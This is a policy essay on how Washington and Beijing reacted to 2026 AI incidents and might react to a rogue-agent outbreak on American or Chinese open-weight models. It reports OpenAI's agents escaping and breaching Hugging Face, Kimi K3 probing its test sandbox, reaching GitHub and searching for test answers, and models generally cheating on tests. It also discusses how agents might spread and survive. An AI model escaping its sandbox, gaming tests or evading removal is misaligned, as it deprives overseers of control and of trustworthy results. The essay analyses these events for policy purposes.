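Gao's remarks are a good reason to doubt that China would join a pause, but they don't justify rejecting most of the bills in Congress. The argument about China applies fully to Sanders's bill, which would stop advanced development. Requiring developers to keep an off switch or pay for the damage their agents do would slow them much less. An audit could delay them more, depending on how long it took and whether the company had to wait for the result. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so a two-week audit would not give away the lead, but a six-month pause might.

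Johnson was therefore arguing against much more than the bills required. He may have expected modest rules to grow into burdensome ones, which is a reasonable worry about regulation but is not specific to China. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells more chips when developers don't slow down, opposed the same proposals on the opposite grounds. He said that safety and speed do not conflict and concluded that no new laws were necessary. If he is right that they don't conflict, modest safety rules should not cause the United States to lose its lead.

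### How the incidents looked from Beijing

Chinese state media mostly criticised the Americans for their closed approach to AI, though these accidents gave commentators an easy opportunity to accuse a rival of recklessness. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times on 23 July, presented the Hugging Face breach as a success for the Chinese model that helped the investigators. One expert it quoted, Chen Jing, found "structural flaws" in the closed approach, citing the safety filters that had shut out the defenders. He said much less about the agents' escape.

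The timing helps explain this. That week an American official had accused a Chinese developer of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model, and there were reports that Washington might ban Chinese models. Global Times used the breach to argue against such a ban. But another expert it quoted, Liu Dian, said that China and the United States needed cooperation far more than confrontation, and suggested working together to monitor risks and respond to security incidents. The article thus blamed the American way of developing AI but also treated the danger as shared, and a Chinese reader could draw either lesson from it.

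Thorbecke reports that when American executives began calling for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese officials had a reason to distrust the proposal even if the executives were sincere, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped where they were. American executives may also find it difficult to warn China about a shared danger while their own government restricts China's supply of chips.

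Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, responded on 17 September to American developers' call to slow AI development. He told reporters that only the American developers might know how advanced their models were, and that they might be feeling risks that Chinese developers could not yet perceive. Chinese companies, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) (roughly, "Huawei's Eric Xu responds to American peers' call to slow AI development"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he expected Chinese developers might then come to feel the same way as the Americans, and that he wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

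Xu accepted a shared-cause explanation but still recommended going faster, because he thought the danger comes with capability, whoever builds the model, and a developer that is behind is not yet in much danger. In the worked game, both countries usually keep racing when only American developers look more dangerous. American accidents may therefore do little to slow China until Chinese developers have accidents of their own.

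Xu might be wrong about how safe Chinese models are. Thorbecke mentions a Chinese model that had already exploited a loophole in a test environment, and a paper co-written by the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Xu also does not speak for the Chinese government, and he has a commercial interest because Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the equipment Chinese companies use to train their models. He said on the same day that Huawei could not make enough of it to meet demand.

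Official documents were more cautious. In September China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the possibility that this could take the technology beyond human control. Xi has told Trump that AI must stay under human control, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that he would do nothing to stand in its way. It is unclear how much the American incidents influenced these statements. Governments usually take many months to write such documents, and Beijing had worried about uncontrolled technology long before July.

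### Restraint, racing or neither

The blame placed on American companies in 2026 led to much scrutiny but very little binding restraint. Legislators from both parties wrote letters, held a hearing and introduced bills, nearly all of which would limit American developers, as one would expect when the source is a closed American model. But the only new commitments in force by the end of November were executive measures that relied largely on the companies' cooperation, and the FTC was using existing powers. The companies kept launching stronger models after their leaders had called for a slowdown.

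The breaches did not lead to more racing either, and both governments let the existing race continue. Johnson, Trump and Ernst cited China as a reason not to slow down, but none of them argued that the United States should speed up because OpenAI's agents had escaped. Beijing didn't announce a new programme to exploit the American embarrassment.

In June, the government took two models offline with a single letter. It may have moved faster then because the Commerce Department believed the danger was continuing and had a law it could try to use. By the time OpenAI named its models in July, Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion, so there was no active intrusion to stop. The difference could also mean that American officials move fastest when they fear that foreigners will get hold of an American model, and more slowly when the model itself misbehaves, but the first explanation is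 simpler.

In an outbreak, Washington would almost certainly press the developer to cut the agents off at once, and the developer would almost certainly agree, if only to limit its liability. Regulation afterwards is much less certain. The 2026 breaches killed nobody and mostly harmed other technology companies, and Congress has often failed to regulate the technology industry even when both parties wanted to. Deaths or long power cuts would give legislators a much stronger reason to act.

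Congress might respond to an outbreak involving an American model with measures for racing as well as restraint. Solender observes that the two parties now cooperate mostly in crises, and gives examples from the Congress that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. One was a $280 billion law to support semiconductors and research, passed partly to compete with China. After an outbreak, legislators could require audits of American developers and pay for more computing power in the same bill.

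## When the model is American and free to download

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with a single letter. If rogue agents were running on an American open-weight model, officials could send its developer a similar letter, but most of the agents would keep running because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. The developer would still have to answer to Congress and the courts.

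Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American model that is free to download. Amazon (2026) released it on 1 December for writing software and running agents. In an outbreak, the company could block suspicious accounts on the servers where it sells access to Ergo, and it could search its data centres for rogue copies. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) explains that the licence lets anyone run, alter and pass on the model under an acceptable-use policy. But a company with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement before it offers Ergo as a service. Amazon should therefore know which large hosts to call in an emergency, though it has no similar control over private copies.

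Ergo's size would also help. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a copy would fill about 550 gigabytes. Agents that moved files this large between data centres ought to attract attention, but they could instead leave the weights on a few rented servers and send requests there from elsewhere.

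Some copies would probably be in China, since Chinese companies and agencies can download an American model as easily as anyone. A Chinese company with a copy of Ergo might have launched the agents, or it might be using the model only for ordinary work such as sorting invoices. American investigators could not easily find out which without Chinese help. Beijing could study the model without American help, but would need that help if the agents ran on Claude.

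Lawsuits might limit future releases more than any shutdown order. If courts applied Hawley and Murphy's liability bill to a company after a stranger altered and launched its published model, few companies would dare to publish another capable model. The bill would then restrict open release, though Congress had never voted for that restriction.

### The dispute over open release

Before the incidents of 2026, the American government favored open release. The White House argued in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States therefore needed leading ones of its own. It left release decisions to developers and promised to create a supportive environment for open models.

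A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier, and reports suggested that some American officials were considering a ban on businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, had signed it by 3 August.

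The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Hugging Face's experience supports both points, but neither is a way to stop an outbreak on an open model. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". An outbreak would be such a harm, so after one they would find it hard to oppose every limit.

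Many of them have a commercial interest in open release. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Fried points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money running it for customers. Smaller companies want models they can build on. Michele Catasta of Replit, which makes coding tools, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an "awful" precedent. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed even though both depend on selling closed models.

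Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants the government to require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He rejects the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but a defence could take years. Defenders may do better against rogue agents, because people can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if tests delayed its open competitors, although Claude would have to pass the same tests.

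Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose tiered release, in which a developer may make a model only as open as tests have shown to be safe. National AI safety institutes would develop the tests and risk thresholds. Models below the thresholds could be free to download, while access to riskier ones would be limited.

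To cover outbreaks, testers would have to remove a model's safeguards, since users can do this cheaply. They would then check whether agents running on the model could take over machines, install copies of the model and survive removal attempts. They would also need to leave a safety margin, because people will keep improving the model after its release and nobody can move it to a stricter tier later.

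Support for open release is compatible with support for slower development, since a company can publish last year's model and still go more slowly on the next one. On 28 July, four days after the companies' letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

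### Whether Chinese models would fill the gap

The main argument against limits is that users would switch to Chinese models, so the danger would remain and the United States would lose the market. Matt Wood, the AI chief of Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open model from a "trusted, U.S. based organization". Trust in Amazon may reassure a bank that fears hidden flaws in a Chinese model, but it doesn't reduce the danger from agents that a stranger launches on Ergo.

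How much a limit on publishing would achieve depends on what people would use instead. Suppose 100 careless people would launch agents on an American open-weight model if its developer published it, and that their choice of model doesn't affect how likely they are to lose control of the agents. If the developer doesn't publish, and 70 switch to a Chinese open-weight model, 20 pay for a closed one and 10 give up, the number of launches that could cause an outbreak no developer can switch off falls from 100 to 70. If 95 switch to the Chinese model, the number falls only to 95, and the limit mainly changes whose model is behind the next outbreak. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

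Amazon's own tests suggest that a good substitute for Ergo already exists. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at the command line, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63% to Ergo's 46%. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo led 65% to 59%. These tests don't directly measure hacking skill, but they give little reason to think that keeping Ergo private would have made the world much safer.

The argument that a Chinese equivalent is already available is much weaker for stronger models. In Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo succeeded 21% of the time and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13%, but Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 73% of the time. An American company could not use this argument to defend publishing a model as good as Fable 5.2.

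Testers would have to decide whether to consider Chinese models when setting a threshold. They could allow any model no more dangerous than the best one already free to download. American developers would then lose nothing to Chinese ones, but the rule could not prevent an outbreak on a model at that level. A fixed limit might prevent one, but it could also block Ergo while Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed available everywhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

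After an outbreak on an American model, Congress would probably lean towards a fixed limit, because voters whose hospital had lost its computers would not be much reassured to hear that a Chinese model was just as dangerous.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Washington learned that researchers linked to China's military had been adapting an American open-weight model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned Meta's Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They designed the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions, but did not reveal whether it was in service. Joelle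 Pineau, a research chief at Meta, doubted that so little data could achieve much.

Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) calls such licence terms "paper tigers". Cheung also found Chinese studies that used Llama to plan how to jam enemy radar and to help the police.

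Outsiders disagreed about which Llama the researchers had used, even though the researchers' paper was available. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. The researchers may have used that first version, whose weights Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Somebody leaked them within about a week. A tiered release that depends on vetted users could fail in the same way.

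The Republican Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the news by saying Congress needed to pass the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, this bill could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. The article opposes such limits because they would give much of the world market to America's adversaries.

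Days after the Reuters report, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US government agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security work. Fortune (2024) reported that he also suggested China would set the global standard for open models if the United States did not. Agreements with defence contractors take longer than a few days to arrange, so Meta had probably planned the change before the Reuters report. Congress never passed the ENFORCE Act, and the AI Action Plan favoured open release eight months after Meta's announcement.

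People built ChatBIT for their own purposes, so it was not a loss of control. The dispute was about a rival's use of American technology, and both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead. McCaul would have accepted a limit on American developers mainly to hold China back, which makes his proposal closer to racing than to restraint. An outbreak would give Washington a different reason for the same limit, because the model would be a danger to Americans. Legislators worried about China and those worried about rogue agents could then vote for the same bill.

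### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts victims' files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. PromptLock sent written instructions to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month, and the model generated short scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. Its makers designed it to use a copy of the model running outside OpenAI's servers, beyond the company's control.

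ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and knew of no victims. About a week later, researchers at New York University identified PromptLock as their prototype. They had built it to study how such ransomware might work and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing.

The program did what its makers designed it to do and attacked nobody, so this was not a loss of control either. As with LAMEHUG, investigators could identify the model from the program itself, but ESET learned who was responsible only because the researchers came forward. In a real outbreak, the person who launched the agents would have good reason to keep quiet.

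PromptLock led mostly to warnings from security companies and articles in the technology press. The model was American and nobody could withdraw it, but no government appears to have treated the episode as an American failure, probably mainly because there were no victims. The episode also suggests that a model's American origin is not enough on its own to cause an international quarrel.

PromptLock also complicates the case for testing models before release. OpenAI had delayed its open-weight model in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, and Özcan and colleagues thought this might set an important precedent. PromptLock could still use the published model because it needed only ordinary programming skills from it. Any threshold strict enough to prevent this would rule out nearly every useful coding model. A threshold aimed at outbreaks could rule out fewer models, since agents need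 much rarer skills to spread and survive.

### How Beijing could use an American outbreak

Beijing could easily accuse an American company of releasing a dangerous model to the public with no means of stopping it, and the American government of encouraging such releases. If agents running on Ergo were disrupting Chinese ports while Washington explained that it could not switch the model off, Chinese diplomats could demand compensation and technical help.

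The Chinese government might also use the outbreak more quietly. Its engineers could run Ergo themselves to learn how the agents had spread. Its hackers could launch more agents on the same model, knowing that investigators would trace the weights to Amazon. American officials would remember ChatBIT and might suspect this even if it never happened. They could then accuse China over an outbreak that ran on an American model.

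Beijing would find it awkward to condemn the release because China itself relies on open weights. If Amazon was reckless to publish Ergo, Moonshot was at least as reckless to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the higher overall score. Foreign governments that accepted this argument might ban both models, and Chinese developers would then lose customers they had won by giving their models away. Global Times would also have to explain its July article, which favoured open Chinese models over closed American ones.

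Beijing would therefore do better to blame Amazon's safety testing than open release. That explanation is specific to one maker, and in the worked game such explanations usually leave both countries racing. A Chinese complaint about open release would be more credible if Beijing had already restricted what its own developers could publish. Washington would then find it harder to argue that an American limit would leave the market to Chinese models.

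## When the model is Chinese and free to download

If rogue agents were running on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the American government could study the weights and clear infected machines in the United States, much as it could with Amazon's Ergo. But it could not summon Moonshot's engineers to Congress or demand their training records, because the company is in Beijing. Most of the limits American legislators proposed in 2026, such as audits and liability for damage, would be hard to enforce there. The measures left to Washington would mostly affect China, and officials under pressure to respond could announce few steps without also accusing another country.

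American politicians would risk little by accusing Moonshot, because few American voters have a stake in a Chinese start-up. Limits on OpenAI would hurt American employees and investors. The White House already accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). After an outbreak, people who believed that accusation could easily see the agents as one more result of Chinese rule-breaking, and some would suspect that Beijing was directing them. They could form these views before anyone knew who had launched the agents or whether an American model would have behaved differently.

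### What Kimi K3 could do in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for coding web pages, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). But the newsletter writer Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind the best closed models and that its test scores overstated its ability.

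British and American government testers examined K3's hacking skills together. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

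K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, against a simulated network with no active defenders. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Agents would probably spread through such networks first. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

### The report that Kimi K3 had escaped

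On 6 August the American start-up Frontier Security reported that K3 had got onto the internet during a test of its defensive skills. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), Frontier had built its sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from AISI, and expected it to block outside access. But the settings allowed some connections, including to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. K3 probed its surroundings, found that it could reach GitHub, copied the test's official files and searched them for the answers.

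AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users were responsible for configuring Inspect. The two sides disagreed about who left the gap open, but neither denied that K3 used it. So the basic report looks sound, though "escaped" is a strong word for using a connection that the testers had left open. K3 did something its operator had not intended, but it did not break into anyone's computer or leave copies of itself behind.

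Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded more broadly that K3 lacked the internal guardrails of other models. Frontier would have to test those models in the same sandbox, with the same gap, to establish this. Other evidence suggests that many of them would have cheated too. AISI had said in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Frontier's own researchers also warned that other models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reported.

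Frontier had a stronger argument when it said that K3's behaviour mattered because anyone could already download the model. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the American models in the earlier breaches were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered. But this is a difference between open and closed models, and it would apply equally to Ergo.

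### How the reactions differed

The American breaches did far more damage than K3's shortcut, yet some of the first reactions to them were warm. Hugging Face's Clement Delangue praised OpenAI for working with his company to investigate. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, treated the moment as a milestone for the whole field, telling his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". Singer told Bloomberg that K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model".

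Journalists also mentioned nationality more when the model was Chinese. The Straits Times in Singapore ran Bloomberg's story as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), while Satter's July headline about OpenAI's models going rogue didn't mention America. The simplest explanation is that readers know OpenAI and many had never heard of Moonshot. But people who see only the headlines will associate one accident with OpenAI and the other with China.

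The early reports also made K3's feat sound greater than it was. The Straits Times' version described the sandbox as the British government's. A later version of the Bloomberg story, in Insurance Journal (2026), clarified that Frontier had run the test independently with software anyone could use. For a few hours, readers could reasonably have believed that a Chinese model had beaten a British government laboratory. A similar mistake on the first day of an outbreak would do much more harm.

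Chinese coverage was relaxed. 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026; roughly, "Kimi K3 has lost control too… star-student AI escapes its sandbox just to find the answers") joked about a model that sneaked a look at the answers. It grouped K3 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and put part of the blame on the sandbox settings. Most of this was fair, but joking was easy because the incident hurt nobody. Chinese journalists might find it much harder to joke about an outbreak.

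These reactions are a poor test of national bias because the incidents were so different. A fair comparison would need a Chinese model that had done what OpenAI's model did. The bills that followed the American breaches were at least aimed at the companies' conduct, but the measures Washington was considering against Moonshot would not have changed how anyone tests a model.

### Bans and warnings

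Officials began discussing new limits on Chinese models before anyone reported that K3 had misbehaved. On 20 July, Axios reported that the administration was again looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of that report, mentions limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to deal with. The department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to it in 2025.

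By mid-October it had added none of them over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the next month officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to do so. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

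They had reason to worry about industry. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that in August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

During an outbreak, an American ban on K3.1 Pro would remove the copies run by law-abiding Americans, most of which would be doing ordinary work. Rogue agents on hijacked machines would keep running. The ban might prevent a few later accidents if careless Americans switched to a weaker or closed model, but careless people in other countries could still download K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would lose American customers, which might slow its next model a little.

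The disclosure plan could be slightly more useful, because a list of the companies that run Qwen legitimately would help investigators hunting for rogue copies. Nobody seems to have proposed the plan for this purpose.

### Chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers that can't import Nvidia's best chips have been renting them in data centres abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that export regulators use. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760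 H100s.

Regulators add up computing power across data centres that operate as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spreading its work among linked sites. A centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that dealers will divert them.

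None of this would affect an outbreak in progress. K3's weights, compressed to half a byte per parameter, take up about 1,400 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Agents could run a copy, without applying for a licence, on a small fraction of the hardware that the rule covers.

The rule could slow the next Chinese model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, which used much more computing power than K3's final training stage. Without rented chips, Moonshot might need longer to train a successor. In July AISI warned that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" before the hacking skills of the best closed models might become available without safeguards (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). If Moonshot takes six months longer to match a closed American model, companies have six more months to use that model to find and fix flaws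 in their own software.

But the chip rule can't hold back models that are already public. Moonshot made K3 much better at hacking by training it further, and anyone else with enough chips and skill could do the same to their own copy.

### Distillation and a faster American programme

Distillation matters to an outbreak because it can transfer a skill from a model that its developer can switch off to one that nobody can switch off. Zvi judged K3 "somewhat distilled". According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that distillers had sent Claude huge numbers of requests to extract its reasoning. Anthropic responded by preventing users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the reasoning harder to extract, and by separating its newer models from its older ones. The federal government then had no general policy on distillation.

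Such defences would do nothing about copies already running, since a model's weights retain what it has learned. They might slow development of the next model, but how much depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation, which outsiders can only estimate. American companies would want these defences even if no agent had ever misbehaved, because they have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their models.

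Washington could also respond by speeding up American AI. Zhou includes support for American open-weight models in the government's response to Chinese ones. After an outbreak, officials would probably argue that the country needed stronger AI to hunt down the agents, as players did in Robot Insurgency. This argument has some merit, but the new systems might arrive too late to help with the current outbreak. They also wouldn't slow Moonshot, and they would give Chinese developers a stronger model to distil.

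| American measure | Copies already running | The next Chinese model | Effect on China as a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | Removes only those that law-abiding Americans run | Slows it slightly through lost revenue | Takes customers from Chinese developers |
| Chip and remote-computing controls | No effect | Slow it by an unknown amount | Hold back all advanced Chinese AI |
| Action against distillation | No effect | Slows it by an unknown amount | Protects the American lead |
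| Faster American development | No effect at first; may later improve defences | Does not slow it | Widens the American lead |

Only clearing infected machines would stop the copies already running, and Washington would need help from other governments, including China's, to do that. China would be less likely to help a country that had just banned its models and cut off its supply of chips.

### Safety motives and competitive ones

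BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the new chip rule, said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing export restrictions. The bureau also cited national security and the promotion of American technology abroad, but its announcement did not mention AI escaping control, so the rule does not look like a response to rogue agents. The rule requires a licence based on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, regardless of how much the company tests its models.

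The policy is also older than K3, so K3's success may have hurried officials but can't have given them the idea. By January the House had passed a bill against remote access, 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). In May the Commerce Department reminded exporters of a 2023 requirement to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

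The administration had not been consistently strict either. In January it relaxed its policy on some Nvidia chips, including the H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case decisions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Selling China better chips for building models would be odd if officials mainly feared that Chinese models were dangerous.

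A useful test of motive is whether officials would limit an equally dangerous American model. So far they have not. The White House's review leaves out American open-weight models, and Amazon published Ergo a few weeks after the government discussed shaming companies for using Qwen. By that test, the American measures of 2026 were mostly racing. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) similarly criticizes both governments, saying they were concerned with who may have AI models and not with what the models do.

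Officials who wanted safety could attach different conditions to the same tools. They could let a Chinese developer rent American chips if it let outside testers examine each model first and withheld the weights of any that failed. They could apply the same threshold to Amazon. Beijing would probably resent the inspections, and many in Congress would object to renting out the chips at all, but a Chinese company could earn better treatment by being careful.

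One official can have both motives, because somebody who believes that only Chinese developers are dangerous will see slowing them down as a safety measure. In the worked game too, Washington gains more by stopping a racing China when it thinks Chinese developers are more dangerous. An outbreak on a Chinese model would therefore give new support to policies that Washington adopted for other reasons.

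### Three readings of the July breach

Commentators drew conflicting conclusions about Chinese models from the Hugging Face breach, even though the agents were American. The political analyst Anders Corr argues for tougher controls on Chinese models. The best argument for this is that a Chinese model could soon carry out the same kind of breach with no developer able to stop it. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier thought that many models could already have done what OpenAI's did with good enough software around them, and he singled out K3 as a rival to American models.

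CAISI's results suggest that K3 was not quite ready in July, but its successor may well be. However, controls on Chinese models would not have prevented the breach. Chatham House points out that the OpenAI model ran on American chips in an American data centre for an American company.

Sherman would judge each model by how it performs in realistic attacks and defences, rather than by nationality, using tests designed by people who do that work. He accepts that Chinese models might contain backdoors, hidden flaws that somebody could exploit later, and that they undercut American companies. He uses Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 as an example of what could be lost under a ban. His view fits the July evidence better than Corr's reading. But his approach helps less if an outbreak is already running on a Chinese open-weight model, because testing a model well doesn't help anyone recall it.

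Thorbecke thinks both countries should slow the race. Chinese companies are putting more resources into agents than American ones, she writes, and even non-technical people in China have been eager to try them. If agents are inherently riskier than chatbots, Chinese ones will probably cause trouble eventually. This shared-cause explanation would reduce the danger most if both governments accepted it, but she doesn't explain why either would slow down first. She proposes that companies and researchers exchange safety information directly, which might help each side learn what the other is risking but would not limit what anyone builds.

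An outbreak on a Chinese model would strengthen all three arguments. Corr could point to the model's origin, and Thorbecke to a prediction that had come true. Sherman could point out that many of the people trying to clear the machines were using Chinese models to do it. Washington would probably find Corr's conclusion the easiest to act on, because it could tighten an existing chip rule and add names to the Entity List.

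### What Beijing could say

The Chinese government might at first say nothing while senior leaders settled on a position. It would then be hard for them to deny that the model came from Moonshot, because once investigators had captured the weights, laboratories in any country could compare them with the file Moonshot had published. Beijing could more plausibly say that the model was not dangerous as published, and that somebody had removed its safeguards or trained it to attack.

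Blaming a foreign operator would be easier still, and it might be correct. If a student in Texas had launched the agents, Chinese diplomats could reasonably ask why Moonshot was more responsible than the student. They could point out that nobody held Alibaba responsible when Russian hackers apparently used its model against Ukraine. American officials would answer that Moonshot had given a powerful model to everybody, including careless students. Both claims could be true, but China would be arguing about who launched the agents and the United States about who released the model.

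Beijing would also question American motives. When reports of a possible ban appeared in July, Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington was anxious about losing its technological dominance and that restrictions would not halt China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The argument would be quite persuasive after an outbreak too, because Washington would most likely announce measures it already wanted. Chinese officials who believed this argument might overlook a real fault in the model.

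The most useful response would be for Beijing to tighten the rules on what Chinese developers may publish. It could do this quietly while publicly blaming the operator, and so avoid admitting that Moonshot had done anything wrong.

### Moonshot's cuts and the debate over open release

Moonshot has already shown a little restraint. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

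| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese open model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19% and kept it from passing DeepSeek's model. Moonshot in effect chose the looser of the two rules testers could apply to Ergo, and published nothing more dangerous than what people could already download. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Every developer that follows this rule can release a model as dangerous as the least careful developer's.

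The protection may also be temporary. Somebody with a collection of hacking examples could probably recover some of the missing skill by fine-tuning the published weights. The test also measures only how well a model breaks into software, and agents would need other abilities to spread and survive. Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score in a competitive market without any known order from Beijing, and American pressure may have been part of the reason.

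China's top leadership has supported open release. The day after K3 appeared, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China, but in the same speech he warned about the speed of AI's progress. Chatham House adds that he called for AI to remain under human control. The two aims conflict because anyone can download K3 and run it beyond the reach of Chinese officials. The Wire China observes that open models have so far suited both Beijing and Chinese industry, but that limits may now be necessary.

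Some Chinese developers, including Z.AI, doubt that open release makes loss of control worse, although Z.AI itself released GLM-5.3 in stages. Chinese companies also have strong commercial reasons to publish their models. Free models have won them users all over the world, and a company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can let those customers run the model themselves. The American chip rule could make this second reason stronger. It may delay Moonshot's next model, but it may also make the company keener to publish the weights when the model is ready.

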